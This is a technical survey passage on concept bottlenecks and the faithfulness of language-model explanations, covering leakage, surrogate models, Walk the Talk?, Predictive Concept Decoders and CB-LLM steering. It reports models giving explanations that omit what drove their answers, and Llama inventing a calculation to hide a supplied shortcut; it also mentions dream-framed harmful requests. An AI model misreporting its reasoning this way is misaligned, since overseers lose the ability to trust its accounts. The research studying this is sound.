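Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines are poorly suited to such reasoning tasks, and the accuracy results in the table support this. They also consider the joint model's explanations better because those explanations indicate the correct answer more often. But leakage would have the same effect, since a joint model can use its own predicted answer when it writes the explanation. They also measured how much adding each explanation to the question changed the predictor's accuracy. With three choices, the joint model's explanations lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the pipeline's lowered it by 12.1, compared with the question alone. This again favours the joint model, but the measure doesn't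 adjust for leakage.

A joint model isn't a bottleneck, because its answer need not depend on the explanation. To look for a connection between the two, Wiegreffe and colleagues added noise to the input and measured which input words influenced each output. The answer and the explanation became unreliable at similar levels of noise and depended on similar words. The researchers present these similarities as necessary conditions for a faithful explanation, but a model could meet both even if its explanation had no effect on its answer.

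### Making text the only path

Newer designs again predict the answer from the explanation alone. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) applies this restriction to the reasoning text that a language model writes before answering. Ordinarily the model can still read the question when it produces the answer, so it can ignore its own reasoning. In a Markovian language model, an update function u reads the question and writes a reasoning text s, and a policy π predicts the answer from s alone. Training rewards reasoning text that helps π predict the answer.

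This removes the side channel, but the definition allows s to contain only the answer. Whether that happens presumably depends on the task. A model may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to find the answer, in which case the answer depends on those steps. If the model can answer a question at once, the text could be a justification added afterwards.

It's also hard to penalise leakage in a strict bottleneck. Hase and colleagues tried training explanations with the reward

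α log p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)

where ŷ is the model's output and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards explanations that help someone who also has the input, and the second penalises those that reveal the output by themselves. For one joint model, this reduced the share of leaking explanations on the commonsense questions from 85.6% to 75.2%, though only one of four models had a statistically significant improvement in LAS. In a strict bottleneck, the explanation has to determine the output by itself, so the second term would penalise exactly what the design requires.

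*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* introduces LangCBM, an image classifier that uses text as its bottleneck. A model that handles both images and text describes the visual concepts in a picture, and a small extraction and classification stage predicts the label from the description. Training uses example descriptions, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. The extraction stage could reduce leakage if it discards everything except the named concepts, because style and word order would then not reach the classifier. It would not help if the first model recognised the object and described the concepts that such objects usually have.

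Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, keep the whole text. For most datasets, a frozen Qwen3-VL-2B model writes five captions per image from a prompt asking for visible attributes such as colour, shape and texture. A filter replaces class names and broader category terms with phrases like "the object". A RoBERTa classifier then predicts the class from each caption and averages the results. Accuracy was 76.9% on the bird photographs used in many earlier concept bottlenecks and 93.7% on 101 kinds of food. On 102 kinds of flowers it was 84.2%, while the image-based bottlenecks in the comparison reached 94% to 99%. The systems use different image models, so the differences in accuracy don't isolate the effect of using captions.

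Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free by construction". It does guarantee that there is no side channel, because the classifier never sees the image. It also guarantees that training the classifier can't change the captions to secretly encode the class, because the captioning model is frozen.

Neither guarantee rules out leakage, because leakage depends on what the captions contain. Separate training didn't prevent leakage in the digit experiment either. A captioning model that already recognises tiramisu may mention coffee and mascarpone, which aren't visible in a photograph. The filter would remove the word "tiramisu" but leave the ingredients, so the caption would partly describe the class instead of the picture. The classifier can also use any difference in length, vocabulary or phrasing between captions of different classes.

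The filter could itself create clues, because "the object" might appear more often, or in more specific contexts, when the captioning model has recognised the class. Jiang and colleagues considered masking leaky words in explanations but found in pilot experiments that models could exploit the traces this left. In English, for example, the grammar around a masked word can reveal that it was a negation.

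The bird results also give some reason to suspect leakage. The caption system is about twice as accurate as the classifiers to which Saralajew and colleagues gave the human annotators' own labels. This doesn't establish leakage, because captions can describe details that those noisy labels miss, but it is important to check where the extra accuracy comes from.

The experiments that Cagliyan and colleagues offer as evidence of faithfulness don't settle this. They find influential phrases for each class by deleting phrases from captions and measuring how much the class's logit falls. Then they take the 20 classes with the most errors, add the top phrase for the correct class to each caption, and run the classifier again. Accuracy on the bird photographs in these classes rises from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on two other datasets. But the method selected those phrases because they raise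 the logit, so adding them should help whether they describe the image or merely signal the class. GPT-3.5 judged 92% of the bird phrases to be associated with the right species, but a phrase can be associated with a species without being true of a given photograph.

A more direct test would have another model rewrite every caption in a uniform style, to see how much accuracy depends on wording. People could also compare the captions with the photographs and delete any details they can't see in them. If accuracy then fell sharply, the captions must have contained information about the class that isn't visible in the image.

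## Explaining the decisions of an unmodified language model by concepts

Most deployed language models have no concept bottleneck, and many are available only through a service that returns text. To describe their decisions in terms of concepts, researchers can compare outputs, edit inputs or, where they have access, read the hidden states.

Researchers have to decide whether to explain the task or the model. Explaining the task means identifying the concepts that predict the true label, while explaining the model means identifying those that predict its output. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AG News, a story about the American basketball "dream team" leading Spain at half-time in Athens. The story is labelled "World", but a fine-tuned BERT classifier labels it "Sports". An explanation of the task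 has to account for "World", perhaps by pointing to the two countries, while an explanation of BERT has to account for "Sports".

Whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on its use, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, with examples from credit risk and biology. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model responded to, whereas a biologist usually wants to learn about a disease.

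The two explanations can also differ across a whole dataset. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) simulated interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of workplace violence. They wrote the rules that link a nurse's characteristics to violence, so they know the true effects. The table shows the average effect of changing one characteristic, measured as the sum of the absolute changes across the possible outcomes.

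| Characteristic | True effect on the outcome | Effect on GPT-4o's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.271 | 0.594 |
| Age | 1.154 | 0.300 |
| Race | 0.484 | 0.724 |

Race matters least of the three to the simulated outcome but most to GPT-4o's prediction. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are generally less sensitive to demographic concepts than fine-tuned models, and suggest that safety training is the reason. But neither model was trained on the simulated data, so neither could learn its rules, which could explain much of the difference. GPT-4o is also more sensitive to race in the interviews than all three fine-tuned models.

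### Surrogate models

The simplest way to explain a model from outside is to build a surrogate. One scores a set of texts on named concepts, c(x), records the language model's answer to each text, f(x), and fits a readout g to predict those answers, rather than the true labels, from the concept scores. The surrogate is usually judged by agreement, the share of new texts for which g(c(x)) = f(x). The bottlenecks that Stammer and colleagues select by imitating an opaque teacher are surrogates. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes a medical version, in which researchers question a language model about many simulated patients, fit a regression to its answers and read the coefficients.

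A surrogate's agreement with the model should be compared with a baseline. If the model recommends 90% of restaurants, a surrogate that always predicts "recommends" agrees with it 90% of the time. Even agreement far above the baseline doesn't establish that the model uses the surrogate's concepts.

Suppose a model responds only to tone. It answers "doesn't recommend" for the 400 angry reviews among 1,000 and "recommends" for the rest. Of the angry reviews, 380 complain about the service, as do 30 of the calm ones. A surrogate that predicts the model's answer from the single concept "complains about the service" agrees with the model on 380 + 570 = 950 reviews, or 95%. If someone deletes the complaint from 100 of the angry reviews but leaves them angry, the surrogate changes its prediction for all 100, although the model's answers stay the same.

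A surrogate can also agree with an accurate model because both are usually right. If a model gets 95% of labels right, a surrogate fitted to the true labels may agree with it nearly as often as one fitted to its answers, even though the first contains no information about the model. Reporting agreement separately for the texts the model gets wrong would therefore help.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when one language model stands in for another. It compared eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For the median pair, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting a sentence on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. The models' predictions agreed partly because the models agreed on the right answer. For Llama 3-8B and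 GPT-4o, the figure for predictions was 66% across all questions, but 42% and 35% within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer.

Some surrogates describe how concepts relate to each other as well as how they affect the answer. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the true labels with a model's own predictions and ask the model for concepts that distinguish the predicted classes. The model then rewrites each text in a chain of small steps, each meant to change one concept, and an algorithm infers a causal graph from the results. They apply the method to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b.

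The graph uses the model's own predictions, so it doesn't just explain the task. But the method assumes that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts, so the graph can't show that a concept is missing. Each concept score also records which classes the concept supports, according to the model. For instance, a headache might count as evidence for migraine and sinusitis. These scores could predict the answer well because of label leakage.

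### High-Impact Concepts

Zhao and colleagues looked for concepts in a text classifier's hidden states and trained them to affect its predictions. Their method, HI-Concept, represents each concept by a vector vᵢ. A text with hidden state h gets the score h·vᵢ for that concept, or 0 if the product is below a threshold. A small network rebuilds the hidden state from ten of these scores, and the classifier's own output layer turns the rebuilt state into a prediction.

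HI-Concept is trained to match the original model's predictions, reconstruct the hidden state accurately, and find concepts that are distinct and correspond to actual examples. Its causality loss also rewards large changes in the class probabilities when a concept's score is set to zero. For BERT on AG News, the table compares versions of HI-Concept with ConceptSHAP, the earlier method it extends, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

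| Method | Agreement with BERT | Average change in agreement after deleting one concept |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99.79% | 0.01 points |
| ConceptSHAP | 93.46% | 4.44 points |
| HI-Concept without the causality loss | 99.92% | 2.95 points |
| HI-Concept | 99.90% | 10.54 points |

Three of the methods agree with BERT almost perfectly, but the effect of deleting one concept varies greatly among them. A method's agreement with BERT is therefore a poor guide to how much a prediction depends on any one concept.

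The larger effect in the last row is weaker evidence about BERT than it looks. Deleting a concept changes the rebuilt hidden state, not BERT's own, and the causality loss trains the rebuilding network as well as the concept vectors. That network can become more sensitive to deletion even if the concepts are no closer to what BERT uses. A small effect is also ambiguous, because two concepts may carry the same information, in which case deleting only one changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the method as an aid, not as ground truth.

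In another test, four people chose up to three words that they thought most influenced BERT's prediction in each of 100 news stories. HI-Concept gave the chosen words an average importance of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. But the annotators saw only the text and the prediction, so they could only choose words that seemed like good reasons for the answer. If BERT relied on a shortcut people wouldn't expect, a method that correctly identified it would score poorly on this test.

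### Walk the Talk?

Language models can also explain their own answers, but the concepts they cite may differ from those that influenced the answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

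Their method measures such gaps in five steps.

1. GPT-4o lists the distinct concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, with their current values and plausible alternatives. It also puts each concept in a broader category, such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o edits the question to replace or remove one concept, with instructions to keep everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and each edited question 50 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
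4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as influential.
5. For each question, the method correlates the concepts' measured influence with how often the explanations cite them.

The influence of concept C on question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

where Y is the answer and c′ is an alternative value of C. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 if the edit doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. The citation rate, EE, is the average probability that an explanation presents C as influential, taken over the original and edited versions. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across a question's concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the most influence.

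Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit one Bayesian model to the whole dataset. This model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. A second model pools the correlations across questions.

The experiment used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. For the medical questions, it only removed concepts, because it is hard to judge the significance of a small change in a patient's test result. The brackets in the table contain 90% credible intervals.

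| Faithfulness | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gives the most faithful explanations, but the intervals overlap too much to be confident of that. The individual questions are more informative. In one, two men are helping at a bake sale: a low-income man, who asks for help with measurements, and a rich man, who double-checks the oven. The question is who is "generally incompetent".

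| Concept | GPT-3.5: influence | Cited | GPT-4o: influence | Cited | Claude: influence | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question. The GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous, but when the edit removed any mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help. Ambiguity can't be the whole reason, since the actions had not changed. Matton and colleagues attribute the original answer to safety training that discourages judgments about social groups, which is plausible, but the experiment shows only that mentioning wealth affected the answers. When they swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became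 more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help, who was now rich, and its explanations again left wealth out.

Such details matter more than the scores because explanations with different faults can get the same score. Across the dataset, GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the apparent effect of safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often hid social bias, arguably the worse fault.

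The bake-sale question also shows a weakness in the score. Claude's answers hardly depended on any of the three concepts, so there was almost no variation in influence to compare with its citations. Its faithfulness score of 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00, must therefore come largely from the other questions. Pooling the questions also affects GPT-4o's score, which is reported as −0.34, although the correlation between the figures in the table is −0.50.

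One medical question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists that she is fat. Her mental state on arrival had the most influence on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less influence (0.07 and 0.10).

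The method depends on GPT-4o's edits, which sometimes contain errors, and it can miss the influence of correlated concepts. If two details both imply that a patient is pregnant, removing one may not change the model's answer. Independent tests by Toker and colleagues also suggest that edits by language models can mislead. They compared eight ways of explaining five models on their simulated texts. One measure was how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two concept changes. Edits by language models scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, although they had done best in earlier tests on CEBaB. The best method, which scored 0.74, finds an existing text that is similar but has a different value of the concept, then compares the model's outputs for the two. These results may not fully apply to *Walk the Talk?*, because Toker and colleagues let a change in one concept alter others that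 depend on it, while Matton and colleagues try to hold the others fixed.

The three models that Matton and colleagues compared and the five that Toker and colleagues explained in 2026 all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method should still work on newer models, since it needs only text. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because users can't see the probabilities of those models' answers. Sampling 50 answers removes the need for those probabilities but takes many more calls.

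### Predictive Concept Decoders

With access to a model's hidden states, one can train a second model to answer questions about them. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, do this through a sparse list of concepts. Their system, from the research organisation Transluce, has two parts. An encoder reads the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at one layer and scores 32,768 concepts for each token:

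a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

Here, a is the token's hidden state, and TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb turns those scores back into a vector. The decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives these vectors and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects can't depend on the question.

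In the first stage of training, on web text, the encoder reads the hidden states for 16 tokens and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. After 72 million tokens, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as marital status. A separate system writes a description of each concept from the texts that activate it.

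The decoder detected some things that Llama did not report when asked. In one test, prompts disguised requests for dangerous instructions, for example as a lesson in a dream. The decoder mentioned the harmful request for 50% of the dream prompts, and every other method did so for less than 30%. In another test, the prompt gave Llama the answer to a mathematical question as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked directly, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation, but the decoder often reported the shortcut.

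Much of this success did not depend on the concepts. The version that did best on the secret shortcuts had no bottleneck and passed the full hidden states to the decoder. Removing the bottleneck also more than tripled performance on one kind of disguised request. Sixteen concepts per token evidently leave out a good deal of information that the decoder could use.

The concepts are most useful for checking the decoder's claims. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was "more concerned about the user or itself", it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues regard this as independent support, since a different process produced the descriptions. The support is weak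 because the description also covers full stops and references to future events, and because interpreting the result requires knowing how often the concept is among the most active on harmless requests. The question also suggests self-protection as a possible answer.

Their evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates. Suppressing neurons changes the model's computation, whereas an active concept only indicates that information is present.

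The concepts' descriptions may also be a poor guide to the information the decoder uses. One prompt described the user as having male-pattern genetics, and the relevant concepts were "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". A decoder can learn that these concepts are associated with men, but a reader who took the descriptions literally would conclude that the conversation mentioned Jeff and Luis.

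### Outside explanations and built-in bottlenecks

An explanation that leaves the model unmodified can describe the model people use. Replacing that model with a concept bottleneck produces a different one, which may reach its answers differently. Editing the input also tests the whole path from text to answer, including influences missing from the concept list. Changing a concept score in a bottleneck tests only the step from scores to answer, so it can't reveal that a score meant to measure price responds to anger in the text.

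No set of edits can rule out the influence of a concept that nobody tested. A bottleneck without a side channel at least guarantees that only its scores affected the output. With a fixed linear readout, it also gives each score's exact contribution to a single prediction.

The two approaches work well together because running both the original review and an edited version through a bottleneck would show how much each change in a concept score contributes to the new prediction.

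## Adding a concept layer to a pretrained text generator

Scores for food, service and price may be enough to predict whether a reviewer recommends a restaurant, but they can't determine the next word of the review. Suppose a generator computed every word from a single score for "positive review". If the score was the same after "The soup was" and after "We sat by the", the generator would give "superb" the same probability in both places.

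A longer list of concepts would help, but the next word also depends on grammar, names mentioned earlier and how the sentence began, which no short list can fully cover. Designers therefore add unnamed units alongside the named ones. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* that a generator without unnamed units would lose an unacceptable amount of performance.

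The unnamed units are a side channel, so these generators don't meet Koh and colleagues' definition of a concept bottleneck. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses the term "concept sidechannel models" for any model that predicts from concepts plus something else, such as an embedding of the input. A classifier's side channel may only have to make up for a few missing concepts, but in a generator with two or four named concepts, it has to supply nearly all the information that distinguishes one next word from another.

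### How the output can ignore the named concepts

If the readout is linear, the logit for token v is

z_v = Σⱼ w_vj cⱼ + Σₘ r_vm uₘ + b_v

where the cⱼ are the named scores and the uₘ are the unnamed units. Suppose two models are writing a positive review, and the next word after "The soup was" must be "superb" or "cold". The illustrative numbers below are differences between the logits of the two words.

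| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the named concepts | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Contribution of the unnamed units | 0 | +1.9 |
| Probability of "superb" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of "superb" after a user changes the concept to "negative" | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both models predict the text equally well, and both can have perfectly accurate concept scores. Ordinary training therefore does not favor model A, even though only model A responds to the correction.

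### CB-LLM's two layers and five losses

Sun and colleagues try to produce something like model A in the version of CB-LLM for text generation. They start from Llama-3-8B and feed its last hidden state into two layers side by side. The concept layer has one unit per concept and sets negative values to zero, while the unsupervised layer has unnamed units. One linear layer turns both sets of values into token logits. Fine-tuning minimises

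L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

1. L_c, the concept loss, compares the concept layer's scores with the text's concept label.
2. L_t, the token loss, is the usual loss for predicting the next token.
3. L_d, the detection loss, trains an extra linear classifier to predict the concept label from the unnamed units.
4. L_e, the negative entropy, is Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the extra classifier's probability for concept k. It trains the unnamed units to make all these probabilities equal. With four concepts, its lowest value is −log 4, or about −1.39, when each probability is 0.25.
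5. R(W) is the penalty on large weights that CB-LLM's text classifier also uses. Here it applies to the weights from the named concepts to the tokens.

This is called adversarial training because L_d and L_e work against each other. The extra classifier learns to detect the concept in the unnamed units, while those units learn to make it undetectable. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

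The penalty R(W) makes the readout easier to interpret, but it also slightly biases training toward model B, because it penalizes large weights on the named concepts but not on the unnamed units. The adversarial losses have to overcome this bias as well.

The experiments used SST2, Yelp, AG News and DBpedia, with the last three cut to 100,000 texts each. The concepts were the datasets' class labels, which made it possible to measure the accuracy of the scores. The Yelp generator has two named concepts, "positive" and "negative", and none of the Yelp classifier's 248 phrases, such as "overpriced". Sun and colleagues point out that their embedding method could supply labels for other concepts, but the experiments didn't test this. An explanation of a word in a generated review can show how much "negative" contributed to it, but not whether the complaint was about price or service.

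The scores change with the text as it develops. In one example, the sentiment score is neutral after "zero" and strongly positive after "zero complaints".

### Steering and its cost in fluency

Sun and colleagues measure steerability by generating 100-token texts without a prompt, with the target concept set to 100 and all others set to 0. They then use a separately fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier to check whether each text belongs to the target class. The chance row below assumes equal numbers of texts for each class.

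| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, CB-LLM | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Steerability without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Steerability by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Concept accuracy, CB-LLM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept accuracy without adversarial training | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept accuracy, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
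| Perplexity, CB-LLM | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |
| Perplexity without adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |

Adversarial training greatly improves steerability but hardly changes concept accuracy. A generator can therefore identify the concept almost perfectly while the concept score has little effect on its output, as in model B. Without adversarial training, steerability is close to chance on SST2, about twice chance on AG News and about three times chance on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe it as close to that of random generation, which is fair only for SST2.

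Because the readout is linear, fixing the concept scores makes them add the same amount to a given token's logit at every position in the text. Setting "sport" to 100 raises the logits of some words and lowers those of others, regardless of the sentence. The topic can still build up, since each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next. The obvious comparisons would be to give the fine-tuned model a similar bonus for words common in sports articles, or to ask it for a sports article. But Sun and colleagues report no steerability score for that model, presumably because it has no concept units to set.

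Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in this case the original Llama-3-8B. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so lower values mean more predictable text. On Yelp, CB-LLM's perplexity is 13.03 and the fine-tuned model's is 6.62, which means that the typical token in CB-LLM's text was half as probable. Sun and colleagues call CB-LLM's perplexity similar to the fine-tuned model's, and argue that small differences don't matter because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. The figures do suggest that CB-LLM doesn't usually write gibberish, but the difference on Yelp isn't small. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because repetitive text also scores low.

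Most of the perplexity gap on Yelp appeared even without adversarial training, so removing concept information can't be its main cause. But on SST2, adversarial training nearly doubled perplexity. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Steerability was 0.86 to 0.93 with Llama-2-13B and 0.62 to 0.85 with Mistral-7B. Across the three language models and four datasets, CB-LLM had higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons.

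They also built a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and two steer the reply to be benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate on the test set, and steerability was 0.91. The detection units show which words of a request raised the harmfulness score. But anyone who can set the steering units can also make the chatbot produce toxic replies.

### What adversarial training can miss

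Higher steerability shows that the named concepts gained influence, but the unnamed units may still hold information about them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, give good reason to check for this separately. They trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from each network's internal representation, and trained the network to make the adversary fail.

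The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the networks and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same representations. For race in the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new classifier 56.0%. In the mention task, adversarial training lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.1% for race, but only from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

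CB-LLM's adversary is weaker than theirs because it is linear. A linear adversary is not enough even though the readout is also linear, as a constructed example shows. The example has two unnamed units, each +1 or −1, and the four combinations below are equally common. The last four columns are the units' contributions to the logits.

| u₁ | u₂ | Review | "superb" | "delicious" | "cold" | "bland" |
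|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Positive | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | Positive | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | Negative | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| −1 | +1 | Negative | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Each logit is a weighted sum of the two units. A linear classifier trained to predict the sentiment can do no better than output a probability of 0.5 in every row, which is what L_e rewards. Yet the unnamed units alone make the next word match the sentiment more than 99% of the time. CB-LLM's unnamed units may not encode sentiment this way, but its losses would not prevent it. A better check would freeze the trained model and measure how accurately a new, nonlinear classifier can predict the concept from the unnamed units.

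Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept from a model's representations, has run into the same problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that existing linear methods protect only against linear classifiers, while nonlinear ones offer limited guarantees. In their own method, an encoder turns a representation x into z = e(x), and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept c. The loss is

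‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the data, where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that can also detect nonlinear relationships. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z contains everything in x except the concept. Decoding z with a different value of c also changes the concept, much as steering does in CB-LLM.

That guarantee doesn't cover what training achieves in practice, and it assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is rarely true of text. If the unnamed units make "goalkeeper" likely, they contain information about whether the article is about sport, and removing all of it would also remove much of the information needed to write the article. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) examines this trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping a representation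 useful. The higher perplexity on SST2 may be an example of this trade-off.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* takes another approach, dropping the whole side channel at random during a classifier's training. This encourages the classifier to use concepts where they are sufficient. A user can also switch off the side channel completely at prediction time. The approach is less promising for a generator like CB-LLM, because with only two sentiment scores left, the generator could learn little more than which words are common in positive and negative reviews.

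### A protein model with measurable concepts

Ismail and colleagues apply a similar design to proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Their model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a sequence, as BERT does with words. It has 718 concepts, including the organism a protein comes from, its function, and physical properties such as electric charge.

The model predicts a value ĉᵢ for each concept from a summary of the whole sequence, then multiplies it by a learned vector eᵢ. A linear decoder combines these products with an "unknown" vector for each hidden position. The loss adds the error in predicting the hidden amino acids, the error in the concept values, and a penalty on the cosine similarity between the known and unknown parts. This penalty replaces CB-LLM's adversary but, like the adversary, doesn't guarantee that the unknown part is free of concept information. If the known part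 is (c, 0) and the unknown part is (0, c), their cosine similarity is 0 even though both contain the concept. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some concept information can remain in the unknown part.

The main advantage of proteins is that a formula can check whether steering worked. Ismail and colleagues tested 14 properties that software can calculate from a sequence. In each test, they hid the 5% of a protein's amino acids with the most influence on the property, set the matching concept higher or lower, and let the model fill the gaps. The property moved in the intended direction nearly every time. Two other models of similar size, which received the concepts as extra input, were at least 15 percentage points less accurate and changed the property by about a third as much. When the task was to change both charge and hydropathy (roughly, how strongly a protein repels water), the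 concept model moved both correctly in 94% of cases.

Part of the advantage may come from how the amino acids to hide were selected, since this doubled the effect of steering compared with choosing them at random. One of the two comparison models had to use random choices, but the other used the same kind of selection and still did worse.

The weights also agree with known chemistry. Acidic amino acids have negative weights for charge and basic ones have positive weights. Histidine contributes more positive charge at pH 6 than at pH 7. Ismail and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty model by badly scaling the aromaticity values. Its weights for that concept were almost zero, and changing the concept had no effect on the output. A reader could have predicted this failure from the weights without running the model.

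The concept layer did not consistently worsen perplexity. With 24 million parameters, the concept model scored 4.29, between the two models that received concepts as input (4.07 and 4.57). With 150 million, it scored 3.20, worse than both (2.62 and 2.74) and slightly worse than an ordinary protein model (2.97).

These results are encouraging for the architecture, but they may not carry over to language. Hydropathy is an average over amino acids, so each amino acid has a fixed effect on it, which suits a linear decoder. The meaning of a phrase in a review can depend on context, as when "a steal" is praise in one review and a complaint in another. All the tests were also computer simulations, so they show that the model can change calculated properties, not that the new proteins work.

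### Searching for a concept code

CB-LLM has a single score for each concept, which a user can set directly. Some other generators represent a concept by a list of numbers, called a code, so someone has to find a code that produces, say, a negative review. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) shows that an obvious way of finding one fails badly.

The generator's encoder reads a review and produces 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, the reviewer's gender, cuisine and tense. A small classifier, or head, predicts each attribute from its 32 numbers. Together, the numbers form a code that rescales and shifts the language model's hidden states at every layer. During training, the code comes from a real review, which the model learns to reproduce. When someone wants a new review, there is no text to encode, so the code has to come from elsewhere.

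Classifier inversion adjusts the code until the model's own heads predict the desired attributes. If W_a is the head for attribute a, z_a is that attribute's part of the code and c_a is the desired value, it minimises

Σ_a CE(W_a z_a, c_a)

where CE is the usual classification loss. The alternative is a small network g, trained after the generator, which predicts a code from the attribute labels c. Training minimises the average of ‖g(c) − E(x)‖², where E(x) is the code of a real review with those labels. The best such prediction is the average code for that combination of attributes, so one could call this method average coding.

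The main test used restaurant reviews with 40 combinations of attributes. Outside classifiers judged the generated text, and the table shows their average accuracy over the four attributes. Random guessing would give 42.5%.

| Language model | Inversion, combinations seen in training | Average code, one unseen combination | Inversion, 20 unseen combinations | Average code, 20 unseen combinations |
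|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 43.0% | 55.2% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 46.9% | 61.5% | – | 59.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1B) | 41.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5B) | 45.3% | 64.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% |

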